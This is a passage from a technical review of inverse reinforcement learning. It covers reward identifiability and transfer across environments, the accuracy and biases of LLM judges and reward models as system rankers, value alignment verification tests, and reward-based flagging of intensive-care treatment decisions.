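where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent columns. M has one column for the potential of each state in each environment. One column is always redundant because a constant is invisible everywhere. If more are redundant, some other change is invisible too.

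Suppose blood pressure is either low or in range and stays in range once it gets there, with γ equal to 0.5. At Hospital 1, the drug brings low pressure into range 90% of the time, and waiting does so 50% of the time. Giving low pressure a potential of −2 adds 1.9 to the reward for the drug and 1.5 to the reward for waiting. Neither this change nor any multiple of it can be detected from the doctors' behaviour. At Hospital 2, a weaker drug works 60% of the time and waiting still works 50% of the time, so the undetectable changes are multiples of 1.6 for the drug and 1.5 for waiting. No multiple of the first pair except zero is also a multiple of the second. M has rank 3, as the condition requires, and observing both hospitals determines the reward up to a constant.

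Different dynamics aren't always enough to add information about the reward. If the success rates are 80% and 20% at one hospital and 50% and 0% at the other, the invisible changes are multiples of the pair (1.8, 1.2) at the first hospital and (1.5, 1.0) at the second. Both pairs have the ratio 3 to 2, so the rank is only 2 and the second hospital adds no information about the reward.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can satisfy the condition if the state includes something that evolves entirely by itself, such as the weather. No action affects the weather, so we can't infer from behaviour how much the expert enjoys sunshine. This uncertainty doesn't matter when choosing a policy, but it could distort a comparison between two systems tested in different weather.

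A reward often doesn't need to be fully identified to be useful in a new environment. The source experts provide enough information to train the best policy there if an expert in that environment would add nothing to it. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid world where wind pushes the agent around. They used four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern even though they never fully identified the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 required for full identification, yet the recovered reward still predicted behaviour in a third, much more volatile economy.

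### When the data are limited

Rolland and colleagues' rank condition either holds or fails, but with finite data, a condition that barely holds helps little more than one that fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a two-state example in which one state has a reward of 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state changes the probability of the next state by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the reversed reward, −1 for the good state, explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly because their actions have little or no effect on which state comes next.

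With β = 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, the expert picks the better action about 50.2% of the time. You would need roughly 200,000 observations of that choice to be fairly sure which action it prefers. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can choose to stay. An agent trained on the true reward leaves that state about 34% of the time, while one trained on the reversed reward leaves about 64%.

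Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has a space of invisible changes, and the angle θ between the two spaces, ignoring the constants they share, measures how different the environments are for this purpose. If the learned reward explains both experts to within an error of ε̂, the loss from using it under any other dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (C × sin²(θ/2)),

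where C depends on the task. For the hospitals whose drugs work 90% and 60% of the time, θ is only about 7 degrees. Dividing by sin²(θ/2) then multiplies the error by about 280, compared with 2 for a right angle. C can also be extremely small, so the formula explains which pairs of environments are informative better than it predicts actual losses.

They also prove that the loss from using a reward learned from a single expert is small if the possible rewards are bounded and the new dynamics are close to the old ones. This does not contradict the theorems about slight changes, because those allow rewards of any size and measure the damage relative to how much reward is at stake in the task.

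Their experiment used two experts in a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They tested the learned reward first with a south wind, then with no wind but with each command moving the agent in a different direction than before. When the experts' winds were stronger, the angle was larger and the reward transferred better.

### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the old claim that learned rewards transfer to new environments. They generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, collected 100 expert runs from one or more of ten environments, and measured the largest loss across 1,000 new ones. Some sets of environments were "evenly different", meaning that rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments, while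 others were "unevenly different", with some pairs much more alike than others.

| What the expert runs produced | Loss × 100, evenly different | Loss × 100, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy copied from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
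| Reward from environments chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. Learned rewards clearly did better only when they came from several environments, and in the uneven sets the choice of environments also mattered. A reward learned by visiting all ten environments in turn barely beat copying one expert, probably because many of the visits were redundant.

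Villin and colleagues choose each environment by how much it should reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts, one that shrinks with more runs and one that doesn't, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the source environments can reveal. In a maze task, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding.

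If only one environment is available, an extra assumption has to replace the second expert. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the reward of one action, in this case giving no treatment, in every state. At Hospital 1, knowing the reward for waiting would rule out adding any multiple of 1.9 and 1.5. But the fixed values have to be right, and doctors' behaviour can't confirm them.

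Hao and colleagues tested their method in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments, then changed the dynamics, the discount and how random the policy should be. The usual method learns the reward first and then solves the new problem, while theirs solves both together. With 2,500 source episodes and the least random policy, the squared error in the estimated values of states was 6.7 with their method and 83.4 with the usual one, but the regret of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A test of the policy alone would have missed most of the improvement, which could matter to an evaluator who reports expected returns.

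Adversarial IRL relies on a different assumption, that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. A classifier looks at steps from the expert and from a policy in training, and estimates the probability that each step is the expert's:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The policy then trains on f − log π(a | s), which rewards steps that look like the expert's, and training alternates between the policy and the classifier. If the classifier eventually can't distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's, D is ½ and f equals log π(a | s). At that point f describes what the expert does under these dynamics, so it transfers no better than a policy. Ideally, h absorbs the part of f that is specific to the environment and r keeps the goal. Only r is passed to the next agent.

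In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) object that a reward for walking usually includes a penalty for large movements, which r(s) can't express. It also couldn't express doctors' wish to keep vasopressor doses low, unless the state recorded the dose. Their variational version lets r also depend on the action and replaces h with an estimate of empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next.

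Qureshi and colleagues tested transfer on two tasks. In one, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot and used it on a version with two legs disabled. In the other, they moved the opening in a maze wall from the left to the right. They report near-optimal rewards and significantly better performance than earlier IRL methods. This is encouraging, but expert behavior in one environment can't establish that empowerment is the right function to put in place of h, so the success may not extend to other tasks. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, both adversarial rewards had already failed before the wall moved, so their failure afterwards is little evidence about transfer.

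The robot and maze tests retrain a policy after the transfer, so a reward can pass them and still score other systems poorly. For example, a reward for forward speed alone might teach the disabled robot to walk well, but it could misrank two limping robots if the faster one uses so much energy that the true reward would rank it lower.

### Scoring a fixed system in the original environment

Most of these obstacles disappear if the evaluator only wants to score an existing system in the environment where the source system operated. When the dynamics and discount are the same, demonstrations from one noisy expert are enough to determine the ranking of policies, so the evaluator needs neither a second expert nor the rank condition.

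Whether two systems share an environment depends partly on how the evaluator describes their actions. A car and a truck have different dynamics if an action is a brake-pedal position, but their dynamics may be close enough to treat as the same if an action is a deceleration that both vehicles can achieve. The problem doesn't arise for language models that answer a single prompt, because adding a token to a text has the same result whichever model chose it.

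Missing coverage remains a problem even when the environment stays the same. With unlimited data, a noisy expert would eventually reach every reachable state, but real datasets are limited. Suppose doctors leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated in only 1% of hours, independently each time. Three untreated hours in a row then happen to about one such patient in a million, so a dataset of 16,502 patients would probably contain no example. A program that always waits would leave every such patient untreated for three hours. The reward function would still return a number for the third hour, but it would depend mostly on how the learning algorithm fills gaps in its data.

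## Scoring other systems in the same domain

If the target systems face the same dynamics as the source system and mostly stay in states that the data cover, the remaining problem is to estimate each system's expected return. To do this, the evaluator runs every system on the same tasks, scores the runs with the same frozen reward function, and averages each system's returns. With n independent runs whose returns have a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard error of σ/√n.

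The tasks should be the same for every system, so that the constants that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt cancel. Sharing tasks also makes the comparison more precise, since a hard task tends to lower every system's score. If the scores of two systems have a correlation of ρ across tasks, the average difference between them has a standard error of

√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

With 500 shared prompts, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the standard error is 0.04. If each system answered its own 500 prompts, the standard error would be 0.063, and each system would need 1,250 prompts to reduce it to 0.04.

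Bootstrapping gives an interval without such a formula. The evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ranking. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the ranking varies. The items drawn must be independent, so an evaluator using hospital data draws whole patients rather than single hours, because one patient's successive hours resemble each other.

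The evaluator can also count how often one system earns a higher reward than another, instead of averaging rewards. This win rate uses only the order of the rewards on each task, so it doesn't depend on the sizes of the gaps between them, which the learned reward may have wrong. However, it also ignores how bad a loss is. For example, a hospital that does slightly better than another on nine patients but lets a tenth die, whom the other saves, wins 90% of the comparisons.

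*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking systems by average score with ranking them by wins. The judges were general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers, not reward functions learned from data. On one set of prompts, ranking 18 systems by Llama-3.1-70B's average scores gave a rank correlation of 0.56 with the human ranking. Converting the same scores to wins raised the correlation to 0.88. Smaller models tend to give nearly identical scores to everything, so the averages barely differ, while the wins keep the slight preferences on each prompt. For GPT-4o the choice mattered little, and on a second set of prompts its averages did slightly better than its wins.

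The last step is to compare the ranking with a trusted one, such as one based on human votes on some of the same systems. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.82 means the rankings agree on 91% of pairs.

### Independent errors and biased ones

An evaluator that often misjudges single answers can still rank systems well. Suppose system X gives a better answer than system Y on 60% of prompts, and the evaluator picks the wrong answer on 30% of prompts, independently of which system wrote it. It then reports X as better on

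0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of prompts. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, here 0.4. The lead shrinks but stays on the right side, so enough prompts will reveal it. With 100 prompts, X comes out ahead about 79% of the time, and with 600 about 97.5%. An evaluator that never erred would need only about 92 prompts for the same reliability.

Errors that favour one system can reverse the ranking, and more data then makes the wrong order more likely. Suppose two systems truly produce acceptable answers 62% and 58% of the time, but the evaluator is biased towards the second system's style and accepts an extra 6% of its answers. As the sample grows, the scores approach 0.62 and 0.64, which ranks the worse system first. If the two results are independent, 100 prompts still give the right order about 38% of the time by chance, while 10,000 prompts do so about 0.2%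 of the time. The larger sample also yields a reported gap of 0.02, give or take 0.013, which looks like solid evidence that the second system is better.

Pairwise accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it counts errors without recording which system they favour. The bootstrap can't either, because every resample contains the same bias.

### Reward models and prompted judges as rankers

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well evaluators rank systems. It combined each evaluator's scores over many outputs into a ranking and compared that with a human ranking based on Chatbot Arena votes. The 48 evaluators produced 1.5 million scores for answers by 63 systems to the same 500 prompts. Eight evaluators were reward models. The other 40 were judges made by prompting ten language models in four ways: to give a number from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels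 from "very bad" to "very good", to say yes or no on whether the answer was good, or to compare the answer with one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Evaluator | Kind | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted, five labels | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, comparison | 0.82 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.79 |
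| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted, yes or no | 0.78 |

Reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as prompted models many times their size, but only slightly better than a prompted model of their own size that had not been trained as a reward model. The table shows each model's best result over four ways of combining scores and, for prompted models, over four kinds of instructions as well. Reporting the best result slightly inflates the performance of all the models, and of the prompted models most.

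For prompted judges, the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking for numbers or labels worked best overall, although many researchers recommend asking for comparisons. Gera and colleagues also found that the evaluators that scored best on RewardBench, which tests choices between single answers, did not always rank systems best.

Some judges exaggerated the differences between systems. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, the largest Llama judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve, the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α, to the judge's win rates. An α of 1 means no exaggeration, and an α of 2 turns a human win rate of 80% into 90%. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (r = 0.55), possibly because larger leads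 can be detected with fewer prompts. Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from the human win rates, which are rarely extreme because they pool votes from many people with different tastes. Either way, a decisive judge's win rates aren't reliable estimates of how far one system leads another.

Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a system as the judge's win rate for that system minus the win rate from human votes, averaged over all its opponents, after correcting for decisiveness. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system ranked the systems less accurately (r = −0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many placed it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. A few judges favoured the system built on their own underlying model, but not consistently across instructions.

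These biases are measured against votes on different prompts from the ones the judges scored. The two sets of prompts were similar by design, but some of the apparent bias could still come from the difference. A high τ over 63 systems is also weak evidence that the judges can rank closely matched systems, since most pairs in such a list are far apart.

Gao and colleagues tested judges on pairs of systems with increasingly similar ratings, keeping only pairs that the human votes clearly separated. As the maximum rating difference shrank, agreement with the human order fell sharply for almost every judge. For GPT-4o on one set of prompts, agreement fell by 25 points for pairs about 40 rating points apart, which on Chatbot Arena's scale means that the better system wins about 56% of votes. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model usually faces differences of this size. Gao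 and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of judgements, using more prompts is better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

### Pooling several judges

An ensemble can't correct a bias that most of its members share, such as the one towards Athene-70B. Pooling judges who differ causes other problems. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, show that treating judges of unequal quality as interchangeable can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" as comparisons accumulate. Their remedy gives each judge k a sensitivity γₖ:

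P(judge k prefers system i to system j) = sigmoid(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where s is a system's quality. A judge with γ near 0 chooses almost at random and has little influence on the result. The algorithm estimates the qualities and the sensitivities together, without any correct answers. In simulations that followed this model, its 95% intervals contained the true quality about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model missed it more and more often as the data grew, because they shrank around a biased estimate.

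Unequal sensitivity alone is a fairly mild problem, though. If every judge compares every pair of systems equally often, it distorts the gaps and the intervals but not the eventual order, because each judge still tends to prefer the better system. The order can reverse in that setting only if judges disagree about which system is better.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, describe a coding question where answer A is correct but terse and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooled equally, the judges prefer A about 31% of the time, and more comparisons only make B's lead more certain. Giving each judge a sensitivity doesn't help, because sensitivity only changes how strongly a judge follows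 the shared ranking, and the expert ranks the answers differently. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for systematic disagreement, which lets them report a separate ranking for each judge. The consensus still favours B, so a user has to know that the dissenting judge is the coding expert to see that A is better.

### Judges that share a system's view of quality

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) describe a much larger reversal, in web search. They scored programs that reorder 100 passages by their relevance to a query. Seven programs relied on language models, and six others, called oracles, used relevance labels from human assessors. One oracle put the passages in perfect order according to those labels, and the rest made deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the best passage with the worst. The judges were prompted Gemini models, not learned rewards.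 The scores below, for 43 queries from 2019, run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages come near the top.

| Program | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a fine-tuned language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
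| BM25, keyword matching | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The four best oracles beat all seven language-model programs when scored with the human labels, but all seven programs beat every oracle when scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, and the same happened with 54 queries from 2020. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of all the programs was only 0.08 and 0.14.

Yet the judge ordered programs of the same kind quite well. Among the seven language-model programs, the published scores matched the human order for 19 of 21 pairs in 2019 and 18 of 21 in 2020. Among the oracles, τ was 0.60 and 0.87, respectively. The judge failed mainly when comparing programs of different kinds. Judging relevance and ranking by relevance are the same task, so a language model that does both is likely to make the same mistakes in both, and the judge then scores those mistakes as successes.

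The oracles may make the reversal look worse than it is. They were built from the same human labels used to score them, so any labeling errors raise their scores. A second group of human assessors would also have scored the perfect oracle below 0.892 if they disagreed with the first group at all. Without a second group, the experiment can't separate this effect from the judge's bias.

Balog and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the judge scores text higher simply because AI wrote it. When Gemini rewrote the passages, the perfect oracle's scores hardly changed, from 0.883 to 0.868 for one year and from 0.818 to 0.825 for the other.

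A learned reward could favour a target system in the same way if both were trained on the same judgements. In the extreme case, the system was trained on the reward itself and may have over-optimised it, which would make its score poor evidence of quality.

### How long a trained judge stays accurate

A frozen reward function or judge also has to score systems that did not exist when it was trained. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using language models trained to pick the correct answer from a pair. These judges are closer to a learned reward than prompted judges are because they learn from labelled pairs, but they output which answer is correct instead of a number.

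The main experiment used competition mathematics problems with known solutions. Singh and colleagues sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model, trained three judges in three ways on pairs from one group, and tested the judges on new problems. They counted a verdict as right only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders.

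When trained on weak models' answers, all nine combinations of judge and training method did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on strong models' answers. Training on strong models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges transferred more easily from strong models' answers to weak ones. On weak models' answers, they were between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on weak models' answers.

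Familiarity with a group's answers seems to matter in itself. The first result could arise without any problem of transfer if strong models' wrong answers are harder to spot, but then judges trained on strong answers should find weak ones easier, and eight of the nine did worse on them. The experiment mostly varies the models' strength, not their age. Singh and colleagues call the strong models newer, but two of them came out before one of the weak ones, and all nine models appeared within about nine months.

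An old judge can be retrained instead of discarded. Using one training method, Singh and colleagues trained three judges on weak answers and then on strong ones. Two of the judges gained nearly all the benefit of training on strong answers alone, and the third gained about half.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. When all the answers were new, 17 of 18 judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on questions they had, by up to 10.2 points.

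None of this directly measures errors in ranking systems, because both answers in a pair came from one model. If a judge becomes equally less accurate on every system, the evaluator mostly needs more data. In the earlier example, raising the error rate from 30% to 35% cuts the reported share for X from 54% to 53%, and the evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many prompts. The danger is that a judge trained on old models might systematically misjudge a new one when comparing it with an old one, which has not yet been tested.

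### Scoring players by a reward learned from play

Fewer studies test rewards learned from behaviour as a way to rank performance, and two of the clearest come from sport. Goals are so rare in ice hockey that statistics based on them favour attackers. Luo and Schulte, in *Valuing Sports Actions and Players with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one such measure put no defencemen among the top 50 players of the National Hockey League's 2018–19 season, and another put only one.

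In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, Luo, Schulte and Poupart learned a denser reward from 4.5 million events recorded in that season, covering 979 players. A state includes the score difference, the period, which team has more players on the ice, which team has the puck, and which of six regions of the rink the puck is in. They learned separate rewards for home and away teams, treating the opponents' observed behaviour as part of the environment.

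Maximum-entropy IRL alone failed to learn that goals matter, because players spend so little time scoring them. Luo and colleagues therefore maximised

L(θ) + λ exp(−‖r_θ − r_K‖²/2),

where L(θ) measures how well the reward r_θ explains the observed play, r_K is a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else, and λ sets how strongly the second term pulls the learned reward towards the goal reward. They then computed the advantage of each action, which they call its impact. Adding up the impacts of a player's actions, as most such rankings do, gives the player a score.

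Validation had two stages, the first of which checked the reward against observed play. Policies computed from the combined reward fitted the recorded sequences far better than policies computed from goals alone, with an average negative log-likelihood of 49.5 against 185.0 (lower is better). Removing the goal term from the combined reward raised the average to 53.9. This is a weak test because IRL fits the reward to that play, while the goal reward was not fitted to it.

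In the second stage, Luo and colleagues checked their ranking by comparing seven ways of evaluating players. They report that their method correlated highly with standard measures of success and stayed consistent through the season. The top-ranked players also included both attackers and defenders. The consistency suggests that the score isn't mostly noise, but a bias towards some type of player would be just as consistent. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because a ranking meant to correct an emphasis on goals shouldn't agree too closely with measures that count them.

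Coverage is better here than in most uses of a learned reward, because the scored players supplied the data. However, the state is coarse, so two passes of the same recorded type from the same region in the same game situation have the same impact, even if one was brilliant and the other barely reached a teammate. The score therefore measures which actions players choose more than how well they carry them out.

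Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting by Reward*, score something else, how closely a player's style resembles a particular star's. They learned a separate reward for each of five professional players of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. As in adversarial IRL, a classifier D learns to distinguish the star's actions from those of a policy trained to imitate them. After training, they freeze the classifier and score another player's clip by the average of

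−log(1 − D(s, a))

over its time steps. A step that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being the star's scores 0.69, and one it gives 99% scores 4.6. A few highly characteristic moments can therefore dominate a clip. Nine steps at 50% and one at 99% score as much as ten steps at 66%.

Analysts from the esports club FNATIC rated 50 short clips, with names and sound removed, for their similarity to each of the five stars. The learned rewards gave the highest score to the right star 84% of the time, compared with 57% for four analysts and 20% for guessing. But the analysts' scores had a higher rank correlation with the raters' consensus, which was the standard for comparison (0.490 against 0.393). Yan and colleagues explain that the rewards identify the best match well but push the other scores towards zero. This blurs the order of second and third choices, which a club needs when it looks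 through hundreds of unknown players.

The identification test shows that a reward learned from a star recognises the same star in new clips. It does not test the intended use, which is ranking other players by how well they would fill the star's role. The test covered one map and one club, and some weapon decorations remained visible, which may have revealed who was playing. If the policy imitated the star perfectly, the classifier would output 50% everywhere and every clip would score 0.69. The scores are therefore informative only because the imitation is imperfect, and they depend partly on the particular ways it differs from the star's play. Even a score that captured style perfectly would not measure skill, since a better player with different habits would get a lower one.

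### A short test instead of a score

Sometimes the evaluator needs only a yes or no: does another system want what I want? Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the smallest set of questions that answers this for any system. They call a policy π ε-aligned with a tester's reward R if, from every state, it loses at most ε of the best possible return:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for all s.

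A small test is possible if both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features and the system always acts optimally for its own weights w′. For each state, the tester takes an action that is best under R and one that isn't, and computes the expected discounted feature totals that follow each. Write Δ for the difference between the two lists of totals. If

w′ · Δ > 0

for every such pair of actions, every policy that is optimal for the system is also optimal for the tester. Many of these conditions follow from others, and a standard method, linear programming, removes the redundant ones.

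An invented hospital example shows how few can remain. The features are hours in the target blood-pressure range and doses of vasopressor, and the tester thinks a dose costs as much as 0.2 hours in range is worth. A dose adds 1.8 hours in severe cases, 0.5 in moderate ones and 0.1 in mild ones, so the tester treats all but the mild cases. If the system's weights are w₁ for hours and w₂ for doses, the moderate and mild cases require

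0.5w₁ + w₂ > 0 and −0.1w₁ − w₂ > 0.

Together they imply that the system's reward increases with hours in range and that the penalty for a dose is equivalent to losing between 0.1 and 0.5 of those hours. The severe case only requires a penalty below 1.8 hours, so it does not narrow this range. Two questions are enough to set these bounds: would you give a dose to gain half an hour in range, and would you withhold one that gains only six minutes? An all-zero reward does not satisfy the inequalities because they are strict.

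The tester can read the reward weights directly, ask for the reward in enough states to solve for the weights, ask for the values of states and actions, or ask which of two runs the system prefers. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary cells and water, two preference questions were enough to test the system. The tester asked whether it preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and whether it preferred crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

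Under these assumptions, a pass proves that the system chooses well in one environment, but a system that always acts well may still fail if it strongly prefers one of two actions that the tester regards as equally good. A pass also doesn't show that the system's reward is right in general. For example, a system that treats a dose as equivalent to a loss of 0.4 hours passes the hospital test, yet its reward would penalise doses twice as heavily as the tester's if someone used it to score other hospitals. The proof also assumes that the system's answers reflect the reward that drives its actions.

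A tester who can build environments can get a much broader guarantee. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward, even if the dynamics differ. In each one, the system can stay in its current state or accept a gamble between the states that the tester considers best and worst. If the tester values a state at 0.40 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the system should accept a gamble with slightly more than a 40% chance of the best state and refuse one with slightly less. If it does both, its reward for that state must be close to 0.40 on the same scale. However, the tester has to see the system's choice in every state of both environments, and nobody can build such gambles for real patients.

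People usually can't write down their own reward, so Brown and colleagues also generated tests from preferences. In a driving simulator, they asked a simulated person to compare pairs of runs, removed redundant questions, and gave the rest to other agents. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. Errors in the human answers become errors in the test, and a test that draws fine distinctions based on a slightly wrong reward will reject good systems and accept bad ones.

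The guarantee no longer holds if the tester can only watch what the system does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a policy that sometimes acts badly may happen to act well each time the tester looks. If a system makes a fatal choice in 1% of its visits to some state, a tester who watches 100 visits has a 37% chance of seeing no fatal choice. Watching 300 visits cuts that chance to 5%.

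They tried three ways of choosing which states to check. The simplest picks critical states, in which the best action is worth much more than the average one. It produced many redundant questions, because states are often critical for the same reason, and its accuracy depended on a carefully chosen threshold. The second checks only the states behind the non-redundant conditions. It needed the fewest questions but passed more misaligned systems than the third, which draws on research on teaching and checks the states along the runs that would best teach the tester's reward to a learner. The third method was nearly perfect in the grid worlds and needed fewer questions than the critical-state method. All three require the tester to know the correct action in each state they check, so a test built on a learned reward is reliable only if that reward ranks individual actions correctly.

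## Flagging actions that give up reward

Flagging also depends on ranking individual actions correctly, and it needs a number to compare with a threshold. The reward of the step itself is an unsafe choice, because potential shaping can give the better of two steps the lower reward. A better number is the loss against the best available action,

loss(s, a) = max Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a),

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in state s, and Q* counts later rewards on the assumption that the best possible behaviour follows. Shaping leaves this loss unchanged, as it does the advantage, and so does S′-redistribution as long as the dynamics stay the same.

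Q* assumes the best behaviour after an action, so a colleague's later mistakes don't count against the doctor who made the first decision. But if a drug is best only when nurses check the patient every ten minutes, and the ward has too few nurses to do that, Q* overrates the drug. In that case, the evaluator should compute Q for the care the ward actually provides.

### When likelihood gives the same answer

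For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, a flag based on reward may add nothing to counting how often people choose each action. In that model, an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β is the noise setting and Q is the soft version, with its bonus for randomising. If V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)) is the matching soft value of the state, a smoothed maximum, the logarithm of the probability is

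ln π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The difference in brackets is the soft advantage, so the actions with the lowest soft advantage in a state are the ones the demonstrators choose least often. Suppose doctors in some state give vasopressors 80% of the time, fluids 18% and nothing 2%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22, −1.71 and −3.91, and any reward that fits these choices under the model must rank the treatments in that order.

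The Boltzmann-rational model, which uses Q* in place of the soft Q, has the same property. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used it in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* to infer what doctors value when they take patients off ventilators. Their reward can help explain the doctors' choices, but within a state it always ranks those choices in the same order as the fitted model's probabilities.

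A less likely action in one state can still give up less reward than a more likely action in another. If ten treatments are equally good, each has a likelihood of 10%, and a rule that flags anything below 15% flags all ten. Comparing each action with the most common one in the same state avoids this. The loss is then (1/β) ln(π(most common)/π(a)), which is zero for all ten.

A reward becomes useful when the action frequencies in the data no longer apply. Suppose a hospital adopts a drug that no doctor in the data gave. Its likelihood is zero, so a likelihood flag would mark every dose. But if the reward is 1 for blood pressure in range and 0 for low pressure, and a trial finds that the drug works 95% of the time, its value over the next hour is 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the old vasopressor. If the old vasopressor works only 40% of the time in a new group of patients, recomputing Q shows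 that waiting, which works half the time, is now better. The evaluator can also plan further ahead than the doctors did. These uses all assume that the reward is still correct after the change, which data from one environment usually can't guarantee.

Even without such changes, a reward can pool data from different situations. With 200 states and four actions, a table of action frequencies has 600 free parameters, while a reward that depends only on the state has 200. This reduction relies on an assumption about what doctors care about, and someone still has to estimate the transition probabilities.

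### Flagging treatment in intensive care

Bovenzi and colleagues used IRL to look for poor decisions in a Boston hospital's intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019. They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each disease, they grouped similar sets of measurements into 200 states. The treatment options for low blood pressure were vasopressors, a single large dose of epinephrine (adrenaline), both, or neither. For sepsis, the options were ventilation, glucocorticoids, antibiotics, drugs that act on the blood vessels, or no treatment.

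1. Fit a maximum-entropy reward, between −1 and 1 for each state, to all the patients.
2. For each decision, compute the expected reward of the next state under the chosen treatment and under the best available one.
3. Give each patient's treatment the score C = (Π exp(r_chosen − r_best))^(1/n), where n is the number of decisions.
4. Remove the half of the patients with the lowest scores.
5. Fit a second reward to the rest.

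The score C equals exp(−average loss). If three decisions lose 0, 0 and 0.3, the average loss is 0.1 and C is about 0.90. Because the method averages losses, it flags whole courses of treatment and can miss a serious error in a long stay. If one of 50 decisions loses 1 and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.02, so the stay scores better than one in which all 50 decisions lose 0.05. For AI agents that use software tools, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the safety of a run by its worst unsafe episode.

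Removing a fixed share of patients may be reasonable for cleaning data, but it is not a sound basis for judging doctors, because the method would remove half the patients even from a hospital that made no mistakes. Bovenzi and colleagues also tried keeping 20% and 80% of the patients and reported similar trends.

For low blood pressure, patients in the 25 states with the lowest rewards looked sicker after the second fit. Their average lactate rose from 4.5 to 5.3 mmol/L, and their average ALT, an enzyme that indicates liver damage, rose from 400 to 813 units per litre. Removing a random half of the patients barely changed either figure, so the score identifies something systematic. For sepsis, the rewards differed widely between the two fits.

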